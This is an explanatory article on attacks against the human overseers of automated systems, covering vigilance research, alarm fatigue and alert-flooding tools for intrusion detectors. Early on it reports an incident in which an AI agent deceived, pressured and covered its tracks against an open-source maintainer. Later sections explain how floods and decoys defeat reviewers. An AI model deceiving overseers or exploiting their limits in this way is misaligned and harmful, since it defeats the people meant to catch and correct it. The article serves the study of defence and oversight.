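# Attacks on the Human Overseers of AI and Other Automated Systems

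## What human overseers do and how they can be disabled

Human oversight of an automated system means a person watches what the system does and can stop it, correct it or refuse its output. Radiologists do this for software that reads scans, and security analysts do it for software that looks for intruders. Maintainers of open-source software review a stream of submissions and decide which changes enter a project's code. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems. Overseers have limited time and attention, and an attacker who exhausts, distracts, misleads or frightens them may not need to attack the system itself.

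In July 2026 an AI agent, a model that carries out many steps on its own, attacked one maintainer in this way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set agents a challenge inside a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked to the open internet for a way to complete the challenge. It researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, submitted malicious code to the project, and invented several online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

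AISI found no resulting harm. It cautions that it had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and that it cannot be certain how far the agent believed the scenario was real. But AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the exercise, and its security team learned of the trouble from unusual network traffic. The maintainer, who had no part in the experiment, was doing ordinary code review. AISI concluded that in several of the incidents the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

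### Oversight and attacks on it

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision of a system by one or more people, who typically have the authority to influence its operation or effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as the work of people explicitly assigned to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk, who succeed if harm becomes less likely or less severe.

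In the running example, a hospital uses an AI tool to mark suspected bleeding on head CT scans. A radiologist who spots a wrong result overrides it for that patient. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns of error across many patients, and a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups. Most attacks on overseers target people in the radiologist's position, who must judge one item while others wait.

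Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. Sometimes the right decision is to distrust the alarm. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when the Oko early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov correctly judged the reports to be a false alarm, according to the National Park Service's biography *Stanislav Petrov*.

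An attack on the AI system changes what the system computes. For example, an attacker can poison training data to plant a hidden flaw in a model, or alter an image imperceptibly so that the model misreads it. An attack on the overseer can leave the system working as designed. In the hospital example, an attacker could target the AI system by altering a scan's pixels to hide a bleed from the tool. The attacker could instead target the overseer by sending two hundred junk scans so that the radiologist never reaches the one that matters, and the tool may process every scan correctly.

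Security researchers have studied attacks on models extensively, but attacks on oversight much less. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a threat model written mostly at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes oversight as a new attack surface, meaning an additional set of points open to attack. The two kinds of attack overlap. Ditz and colleagues observe that tampering with a model also impairs its overseers, because their knowledge of its behaviour becomes outdated without their noticing.

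*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) divides attacks more finely, by whether they target an AI agent's reading of its instructions, the evidence that people and systems rely on, the authority the agent holds, or the comprehension of the people supervising it. Attacks on comprehension are attacks on the overseer in the strict sense, though misleading evidence usually reaches a person too.

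### Four requirements and four kinds of attack

Sterz and colleagues name four things that an overseer must have to be effective, and they regard the four together as enough.

- Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer with a broken stop button lacks it, and so does one whose objections everyone ignores by default.
- Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. It need not be perfect knowledge.
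- Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it. So can a job such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, if it is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for applicants of colour may have power, knowledge and self-control, and the oversight still fails.

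All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. An overseer needs all of them, so an attacker has to undermine only one. Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. If they are right, an organisation that blames a reviewer for a missed item should first check whether an attack had removed one of these three.

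Flooding means sending overseers more items than their oversight capacity, the number they can judge properly in a given time, so that some pass unread or badly read. It removes epistemic access first, because an analyst knows nothing about an alert that is still in the queue. It can then do further harm through time pressure and exhaustion. Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to epistemic access and, in extreme cases, to causal power, because an overseer may not manage to press a button that works only for a moment. A long queue can also remove causal power if the harmful action is complete before anyone reads about it. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to every requirement except causal power.

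Distraction draws the overseer's attention away at a critical moment. A single well-timed phone call might be enough. Sterz and colleagues describe self-control as including the ability to keep attention on the task, so a distracted overseer loses self-control and, as a result, epistemic access.

Deception leaves overseers attentive but removes their epistemic access by giving them false beliefs, as the invented identities were meant to do in July 2026. Security specialists call it social engineering when an attacker uses deception or pressure to get a person to act against their task. Dykstra points to a less direct method, through the summaries AI systems write for their supervisors. A fluent summary can lead a reviewer to overlook missing evidence, and an attacker who corrupts the summary's source material can make malicious activity look routine.

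An attacker may also trick an overseer into handing over a password. Ditz and colleagues class this as a loss of self-control, because the attacker's actions then appear in the system as the overseer's own. That stretches the definition somewhat, since the overseer can still decide freely and has lost only sole use of the account.

Harm includes threats, harassment, and physical or psychological injury. Ditz and colleagues count coercion as an attack on self-control because someone else then controls the overseer's actions, even though the overseer may see what is wrong and have a working stop button within reach. Lasting harm can also reduce an overseer's motivation, and with it their fitting intentions, or drive them out of the job. Bribery also attacks fitting intentions, but it works through reward, so it falls outside these four kinds.

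### Attackers, the system itself and plain overload

People who try to defeat an overseer may be complete outsiders. Ditz and colleagues consider criminals who attack high-risk AI systems for ransom and foreign governments that attack a country's critical infrastructure.

The attack can also come from the system being overseen, as in the AISI incident. According to AISI, the agent was pursuing the task it had to solve, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Such a system has an advantage over most outside attackers because it often produces the information its overseers use to judge it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this problem in a critique of Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument about the risk that its AI systems would covertly work against their developers. The critique objects that the case assumed, without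 demonstrating it, that human oversight works. It lists automation bias (accepting a machine's output instead of checking it), alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation by model outputs as predictable ways for oversight to fail. It adds that if AI systems help write the monitors and logs later used to oversee AI, oversight is no longer an independent safeguard. The critique does not report that any of these problems occurred at DeepMind.

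The overload is often unintentional. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who are trying to do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, actions and results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The agent keeps asking for permission, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue leads to rubber-stamping, or approving without judging. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of such systems erodes the skills that oversight needs. That claim is less secure than the mismatch in speed, because theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, some of them early and some based on users' own accounts. Employers can make the mismatch worse through productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly, which Gaube and colleagues mention.

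A long queue may look the same to the overseer whatever caused it. When the overload is accidental, nobody chooses which items go unread, whereas an attacker wants one particular item to pass and can wait until the overseer is overloaded. Dykstra describes attackers who time their actions to coincide with alert overload, or who exploit approval fatigue where agents generate many small changes. An attacker can also cause the overload, as in a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) where harmless filler actions wore down a simulated reviewer.

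### Why rare events leave overseers so little room

People who watch for rare events tend to be close to their limit even before any attack. The reason is a combination of three rates. The hit rate is the share of harmful events that set off an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that do. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful.

Suppose an organisation's computers record 10,000 events a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate is then 0.1%. A detector catches 90% of the harmful events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which sounds respectable. It produces 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false alarm rate f, the share of alerts that are real is

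b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

and here it comes to about 8%, or one alert in twelve. The harmless events are so numerous that even a small fraction of them swamps the real alerts.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to the automatic detection of computer intruders. Its introductory example is a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

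Axelsson then imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a third of its alerts would be false at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alerts would be real. The hit rate matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing the hit rate from 100% to 70% only reduces the share of real alerts from 66% to 58%. A designer can't freely improve both rates, because a detector that flags more kinds of event catches more intruders but also flags more innocent activity.

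Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for the installation were assumptions. Axelsson also believed, but did not test, that a security officer faced with mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all of them, and left open how many false alarms a person would tolerate. The idea was already old, and Axelsson cites a US Marine Corps field manual from the 1940s for the advice to defeat alarm systems in the daytime, when guards used to false alarms are more likely to be lax.

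Alerts can go unread even when the guards are not lax. Suppose the organisation with 109 alerts a day has one diligent analyst who spends five minutes on each alert. In eight hours without a break, the analyst reads 96, leaving 13 unread on an ordinary day. An attacker then adds 300 decoys, which are harmless events built to set off the detector.

| | Ordinary day | Day with 300 decoys |
|---|---|---|
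| Real alerts | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms, including decoys | 100 | 400 |
| Alerts the analyst reads | 96 of 109 | 96 of 409 |
| Chance that the analyst reads a given real alert | 88% | 23% |
| Chance that a given harmful event escapes notice | 21% | 79% |

The bottom row includes the 10% of harmful events that never set off an alert. An intruder's chance of escaping notice has nearly quadrupled, even though the detector works as well as before and the analyst works just as hard. Reading all 409 alerts would take 34 hours, which is more work than four analysts could do in a day.

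A better detector makes the ordinary workload manageable but does little against a flood of decoys. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, an ordinary day brings 19 alerts, which the analyst clears in about an hour and a half. When the attacker adds the 300 decoys, the chance that the analyst reads a given real alert drops to 30%, only slightly better than the 23% with the poorer detector. The improvement is small because the false alarm rate covers only ordinary harmless events, while the decoys are designed to trigger alerts.

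The percentages apply only if the analyst picks alerts at random. Real teams triage alerts, sorting them by urgency before anyone examines them fully. Good triage would raise the 23%, but an attacker who can guess the sorting rule can build decoys that look more urgent than the real intrusion. The analyst would then do better picking at random.

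## How attention fails without an attacker, 1940s to today

Real watchkeepers become less attentive as a watch goes on, unlike the analyst in the worked example, who reads the last alert of the day as carefully as the first. During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The longer a flight lasted, the more submarines the observers missed, even though they were well trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind.

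### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth reproduced the tedium of the radar screen in a laboratory. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

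According to the National Academies' summary, accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually for the rest of the two hours. People who took a break recovered completely.

Mackworth also gave some of the two-hour watchers a second task. One group had to listen for a telephone, and the waiting made them worse at spotting skips. The phone rang once, after an hour, and a message urging them to try harder sharply improved their performance. Another group watched a second display on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to expect more signals at that point, but the warning had no effect. Shalev concludes that making people more aware of a task's purpose does not prevent the decline. Fatigue alone does not easily explain the decline either, since the phone message restored performance without any rest.

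Psychologists call the loss the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. Later experiments found much the same time course as Mackworth's. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

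The size of the loss is less certain. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss was small when the signal stayed still and larger when it moved. Teichner attributed the larger loss to tired eyes. He also harshly criticized the quality of the research. Few experimenters had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and some people did far better during the watch than in the preliminary test. The smooth curve is also an average, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that it often fits individuals poorly.

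The same research found that people detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the harmless events around the signals arrive faster. This result is less famous but matters more for flooding. According to the National Academies, it holds even when experimenters keep the proportion of signals constant. Irregular timing makes detection worse because watchers can no longer rest between events. The earlier calculation of the analyst's chances counted only unread alerts and assumed that the analyst judged the rest correctly. If the laboratory result carries over to security work, a flood also makes the analyst worse at judging the alerts they do read.

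### Why detection declines

One explanation for the decline in attention is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, and the watcher has no chance to replenish it. In support, several experiments found a steeper decline when the task was more demanding, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. A rival explanation is that the watcher gets bored, gradually withdraws from the monotonous task and starts thinking about something else. Experiments support this too, since people sometimes do worse on an easy watch than on two tasks at once, and they report more stray thoughts as the session goes on.

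Both sets of results could be right if performance is best at a moderate level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high load but held up under moderate load. Attempts to repeat it have not always succeeded. Other researchers think the resource stays constant but people's control over where they direct it weakens, or that people unconsciously weigh keeping watch against more rewarding things they could be doing. This last idea fits the phone message well, because encouragement can change how worthwhile a task seems but can't replenish a depleted resource.

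A different line of explanation questions whether the watchers become any less able to see the signal. Signal detection theory separates two quantities that a simple count of misses mixes together. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person can tell signals from harmless events. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a signal. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

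d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who catches 90% of signals and wrongly reports 10% of harmless events has a d′ of about 2.6 and a criterion of zero. If that person becomes more cautious, both percentages fall. Misses go up even though the person's eyesight and skill are unchanged.

In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fall along with hits. The National Academies conclude that the decline often reflects a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, perhaps because watchers learn how rare signals are. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding conditions, such as when signals are faint or events are rapid. Teichner rejected this method of separating sensitivity from the criterion for vigilance research. Most experiments produce so few false alarms that estimates of sensitivity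 (d′) and the criterion can be badly wrong. More recent work has not settled the matter. One study reviewed by Hemmerich and colleagues found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses of attention, but later studies using the same approach confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

The dispute matters to employers, who should shorten shifts if watching exhausts people and make the work more varied if it bores them. Neither change will do much for people whose attention drops because they have correctly learned that problems are rare.

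### Rare targets and missed targets

Airport screeners and radiologists examine an image that stays on the screen until they decide to move on, whereas Mackworth's observers had to wait for a brief flicker. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether rarity alone causes misses in this kind of work. Volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being another name for the base rate.

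Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much stricter about reporting one, shifting their criterion by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional screeners and radiologists showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The average may be somewhat too high, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. But even the lower end of the confidence interval is a large shift.

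A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Suppose the observer with a d′ of 2.6 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For a prevalence p, the best criterion is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

and it rises as targets become rarer. The table shows the results.

| Share of items with a target | Best criterion | Targets missed | Harmless items flagged | Errors among all items |
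|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.86 | 34% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.79 | 70% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

At 1% prevalence, this observer is right more than 99% of the time but misses most of the targets. An employer who measures overall accuracy would rate that performance highly. To justify keeping the original criterion, the observer would have to regard a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Real searchers don't follow the formula exactly. The volunteers of 2005 also missed more targets when targets were rare, but at 1% prevalence they missed fewer than the formula predicts for this imaginary observer.

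Feedback makes the shift larger. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people told after every item whether they were right became stricter than people given no feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that no target was present. Caruso and colleagues suggest that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for jobs where people seldom learn the truth quickly. A security analyst's work may be closer to these laboratory conditions than a radiologist's, since an analyst who investigates an alert often finds out within minutes that it was harmless.

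People also adjust to how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An attacker who knows this would choose a kind of harm that the overseer almost never sees, even if the overseer catches other kinds every day.

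The effect also appears in clinics. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had mammographers read the same cancer cases in two settings. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers when the cases appeared in ordinary clinical work and 12% when cancers were common. The cases were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap. But readers in the clinic also differed in other ways from readers in the study, and some of the gap may come from the study readers knowing they were taking part in research.

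#### Attempts at a cure

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and others tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that improved detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

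*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists further remedies with disappointing results. Eye trackers that showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not make searches more thorough. Showing half of the items at a time did not help either. Studies of double reading, in which two people examine every image, have produced conflicting results. One team abolished the effect by asking searchers to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present, but this amounts to a false alarm on every harmless image. The effect came back when another team added a second step, in which searchers said whether the chosen item was a target.

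Becker and colleagues had more success with planted test items, although the benefit depended on how closely these matched the real targets.

Some of the failures may happen because searchers have stopped paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls over 1,420 displays. A T appeared on 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

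That result is easier to reconcile with a stricter criterion than it first appears. A person who answers "absent" while daydreaming produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, a pattern researchers interpret as caution. But daydreaming can't be the whole explanation, because it made people slower to answer "absent", whereas low prevalence made them faster. The experiment also relied on people's own reports of what they had been thinking about, and each person saw only one of the two prevalences. Some misses in simple tasks occur because people get used to pressing the "absent" key and press it too soon.

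### A million mammograms without a decline

Regulators have based rules on the vigilance decrement. Some airports limit continuous screening to 20 or 30 minutes, and some cervical screening guidance requires a break every 10 to 15 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found very little evidence from real workplaces for such rules. Only four of 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement had examined people doing their actual jobs. Wartime radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many simulated threats as colleagues limited to 20 minutes.

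The fourth study covered 610,104 women in Norway's breast screening programme. Over the first hundred cases after a break, radiologists' correct detections fell by 5% and their false recalls by 19%. The study had no data on missed cancers, and radiologists may have set difficult cases aside for later.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts, and found no vigilance decrement. The experts detected cancer at the same rate throughout runs of up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. Their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th. The share of women they recalled for further tests also fell, from 4.7% to 3.2%, because they raised fewer false alarms.

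Easier cases at the end of a run can't explain why the experts sped up and recalled fewer women as they went on. The data came from a trial in which, for half of the women, the two experts who read each batch worked through it in opposite orders, and both showed this change. The pattern also didn't depend on how long a session the expert had chosen to work.

The experts' criterion did become stricter over time, as in the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that this caused few missed cancers because the experts began by recalling a great many women with minimal signs of disease. A service that starts with a stricter criterion has fewer such recalls to cut before it misses cancers, which may be why detections fell slightly in Norway.

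The vigilance decrement therefore does not affect everyone who watches for rare events. The English readers were experts with a serious task, and they set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite laboratory evidence that control over the pace of a task improves vigilance. A flood takes that control away. A steady miss rate can still be high, since an overseer who misses 30% of rare targets in both the first minute and the third hour shows no decrement.

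### Alarms that arrive all at once

Nuclear reactor operators cannot choose their own pace. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had ordered the valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

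Many of the alarms were true. One fault had set off dozens of consequences, each with its own alarm. A lower false alarm rate would help the analyst on an ordinary day, but it would have done little for these operators. They needed to know which alarm mattered, and the light misled them about that.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more general problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Mackworth's observers monitored badly after half an hour. Taking over requires skills that operators lose when they rarely practise. Operators also lose track of what the process has been doing, which they most urgently need to know when the machine fails. Bainbridge added that if a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly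 than a person, the person can't check those decisions in real time. Mitchell and colleagues build on this paper when they argue that AI agents erode their overseers' skills.

Industry responded to accidents of this kind by setting limits on alarms. The decisive case in Britain was the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, where two operators had received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the blast. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published guidance known as EEMUA 191. Under this guidance, a long-run average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The American standard ISA-18.2, first issued in 2009, gives similar figures: about 150 alarms a day is a reasonable load for one operator, about 300 is the most that one can manage, and more than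 ten in ten minutes count as a flood.

The analyst in the earlier example exceeds the standard's upper limit even on an ordinary day. Reading 109 alerts in eight hours means nearly 14 an hour, and the limit works out at 12 or 13. With the attacker's decoys, the rate rises to 51 an hour. The comparison is rough, because acknowledging a refinery alarm and investigating a possible intrusion are different jobs, and the limits are rules of thumb that engineers drew from experience. To meet them, a plant removes needless alarms, merges duplicates and suppresses alarms that follow automatically from a known fault, which works because nobody is trying to add new ones.

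### Hospital alarms and drug warnings

Hospitals have the best evidence of what constant alerts do to the people who receive them. Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days in 2013. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 187 per bed per day were audible, so a nurse with two patients would hear about 16 an hour. Of the 12,671 abnormal heart rhythm alarms the researchers examined, 89% were false.

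An alarm can also be correct but need no response, as when a child's heart rate rises briefly during a feed. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and judged whether each alarm had needed a response. About 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward had not. Nurses responded more slowly after hearing more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. This is good evidence of alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, although the nurses who heard the most alarms may also have been the busiest.

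The consequences can be fatal. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, and 80 of the patients died. Hospitals report such incidents voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher. But the deaths can't all be attributed to alert fatigue, because the reports also include alarms that staff had switched off or set wrongly and alarms that nobody could hear.

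When doctors prescribe a drug, the computer may warn them of an allergy or an interaction. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. A high override rate does not prove that doctors have stopped reading them, because if nine warnings in ten are irrelevant to the patient, a careful doctor will override nine in ten. The rate is worrying only when doctors override important warnings as readily as the rest.

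In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied whether clinicians stop responding to alerts because they are overloaded with information or because they have become habituated, meaning that they respond less to a signal they have met often. They examined how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders from their computers. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, the likelihood that the clinician accepted one fell by 30%. It fell by another 10% for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. A heavier workload in itself made no difference. Clinicians' response to a newly introduced alert also did not decline over the months, contrary to what simple habituation would predict. The researchers concluded that uninformative alerts were the main problem, and that removing repeats for the same patient was a promising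 remedy.

This study was observational, and patients who generate many reminders differ from those who generate few. If its conclusion is right, the harm from a flood of alerts depends on their content as well as their number. An overseer could be more discouraged by 300 copies of one useless alert than by 300 varied ones, although software can group copies much more easily.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms. A bone marrow transplant unit at Cincinnati Children's Hospital adjusted alarm limits to each patient. Every day, staff also replaced electrodes and reviewed whether each patient still needed the same monitoring. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell from 180 to 40. This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and it does not establish that patients fared better. A falling alarm count is weak evidence of safety because a hospital can also achieve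 it by setting the limits so wide that monitors don't sound when a patient is in danger.

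## Alert flooding as a deliberate attack, from 2001

Unlike hospitals trying to reduce their alarms, computer security teams have to worry that someone is adding false ones on purpose. In March 2001 the National Infrastructure Protection Center (NIPC), the FBI's cyber-crime division, warned of a program that could flood intrusion detection systems, which watch a network's traffic and raise an alert when something looks like an attack. According to the notice, reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *NIPC Alert*, the program might trigger so many false positives that a detector stopped working, and a hacker could then exploit an unrelated weakness.

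NIPC did not name the program, but Krebs (2001), in *Intrusion Detection Systems*, linked the warning to Stick, which its makers described as a tool for stress-testing detectors. Stick was not yet public. Its author had given the code to the National Security Agency and postponed publication from March to July, according to a news digest from the training organisation SANS (2001). LinuxSecurity's *stick causes an anti hacking panic* reported that some people attributed the vaguely worded warning to "bureaucratic panic".

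NIPC was mainly worried that the software would fail, but Giovanni, who wrote Stick, was more interested in the staff. Giovanni's *Fun with Packets* described an attack on "the human processes that support intrusion detection". Giovanni argued that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms, much as an emergency centre plans for average demand plus a small reserve. Stick set off more than 450 alarms in two seconds. At that rate it could produce 60,000 in under five minutes, and Giovanni asked how anyone would find the real attack among them. The analyst in the earlier example, who spends five minutes on each alert, would need 5,000 hours to get through them all, or about two and a half working years.

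A flood can also fill a detector's storage or exceed the rate at which it can record alerts. Better equipment fixes both problems, but it makes the analyst's problem worse, because more of the false alerts reach them.

### Why a detector with public rules is easy to set off

Giovanni built Stick around Snort, a free intrusion detector. Computers send data in small units called packets, and Snort compares each packet with a list of rules called signatures. A signature might describe packets of a certain type, sent to a certain port number, that contain certain text. Snort raises an alert when a packet matches all of a signature's features.

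Anyone can read Snort's rules, which lets defenders check and improve them but also gives attackers descriptions of packets that will set off an alert, even if they do no damage. Early versions of Snort also examined each packet on its own, without checking whether it belonged to a real exchange between two computers, so an attacker could send isolated packets with forged return addresses and never wait for a reply. Stick used random addresses, so the false alerts seemed to come from all over the internet and blocking a single source did not help.

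Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, named the technique "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. Their own tool, which they did not release, could imitate almost all of Snort's rules. They expected competent administrators to recognise a flood from Stick and worried more about less obvious uses. An attacker could forge alerts that make one organisation appear to be attacking another, or produce so many false alerts that nobody later trusts the detector's records as evidence. An attacker could also repeat a harmless activity until the administrator investigated, judged the alerts false and began to ignore them, then use the same activity in a real attack.

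That last method needs patience but no flood, so limiting the number of alerts would not stop it. Patton and colleagues tested only whether their packets set off alerts, not how administrators reacted, and they could not say whether anyone was already using the technique.

The tool Snot also worked from Snort's rule files. Its developer's documentation, quoted in the mailing-list message *RE* (2004), suggested using it as "just something to keep your friendly IDS monitoring staff busy".

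*An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing* (Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer, 2003) offers some evidence on whether keeping a detector's rules secret protects it from alert flooding. The team generated 949 kinds of imitation attack that reliably set off Snort. Only about 100 of them set off Net Prowler, a commercial detector whose maker would not disclose its rules. But when the team launched seven real attacks, Snort detected all seven and Net Prowler only two. Net Prowler had apparently produced fewer false alerts mostly because it did not check for many of the attacks. It did better than Snort on one of the seven, where it detected the real attack and ignored the imitation.

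### Connection tracking

The Snort project responded within months. In June 2001, Snort's creator, Martin Roesch, announced stream4, a component he wrote partly to defeat Stick and Snot (quoted in Nilsen, 2001, *RE*, a reply on the Snort mailing list). Stream4 tracks connections made under TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

In *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2013) compare a TCP connection to a telephone call. Before stream4 added connection tracking to Snort, an attacker could in effect start talking without dialling, and Snort would raise an alert. With connection tracking switched on, Snort ignores anyone who has not dialled a number and waited for an answer. The attacker now has to send at least three messages, rather than one, to trigger an alert, and has to find a computer on the monitored network that will respond.

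Mutz's team found that with connection tracking on, Snort raised no alerts for any of the 739 imitation attacks that used TCP. It still raised alerts for the other 210, which used protocols that do not set up a connection first. Tracking was off by default in the version they tested. An attacker could still cause a flood by making real connections, but this would take more effort.

Mutz and colleagues also found a way to mislead analysts with a single alert. Snort reported only the first rule that a packet matched, and the team disguised a serious attack so that Snort reported it as a minor one. Busy administrators often look only at the most serious alerts, so they could miss such an attack on an ordinary day. Snort's developers later improved the matching, although the team thought a similar trick might still work.

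In *Re*, another message to the Snort community, Tatistcheff (2022) called Stick and Snot "ancient" and explained that later additions to the rules stop such single-packet tools from raising alerts.

### Throttling without losing the real alert

Connection tracking makes false alerts harder to send. Tedesco and Aickelin wanted to limit how many reach the operator. They doubted that hiring more operators would help much, because a team's capacity grows at best in proportion to its size, and on complex tasks the extra coordination can slow the work down.

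The defence they set out in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) starts with a token bucket, a standard way to limit a flow of data. The bucket gains tokens at a fixed rate until it is full, and each alert needs a token to pass. In quiet periods the bucket fills up, so a short burst of alerts can pass. During a flood the bucket empties, and alerts pass only as fast as new tokens arrive. If the bucket holds b tokens and gains r per second, the most alerts that can pass in t seconds is

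b + r × t

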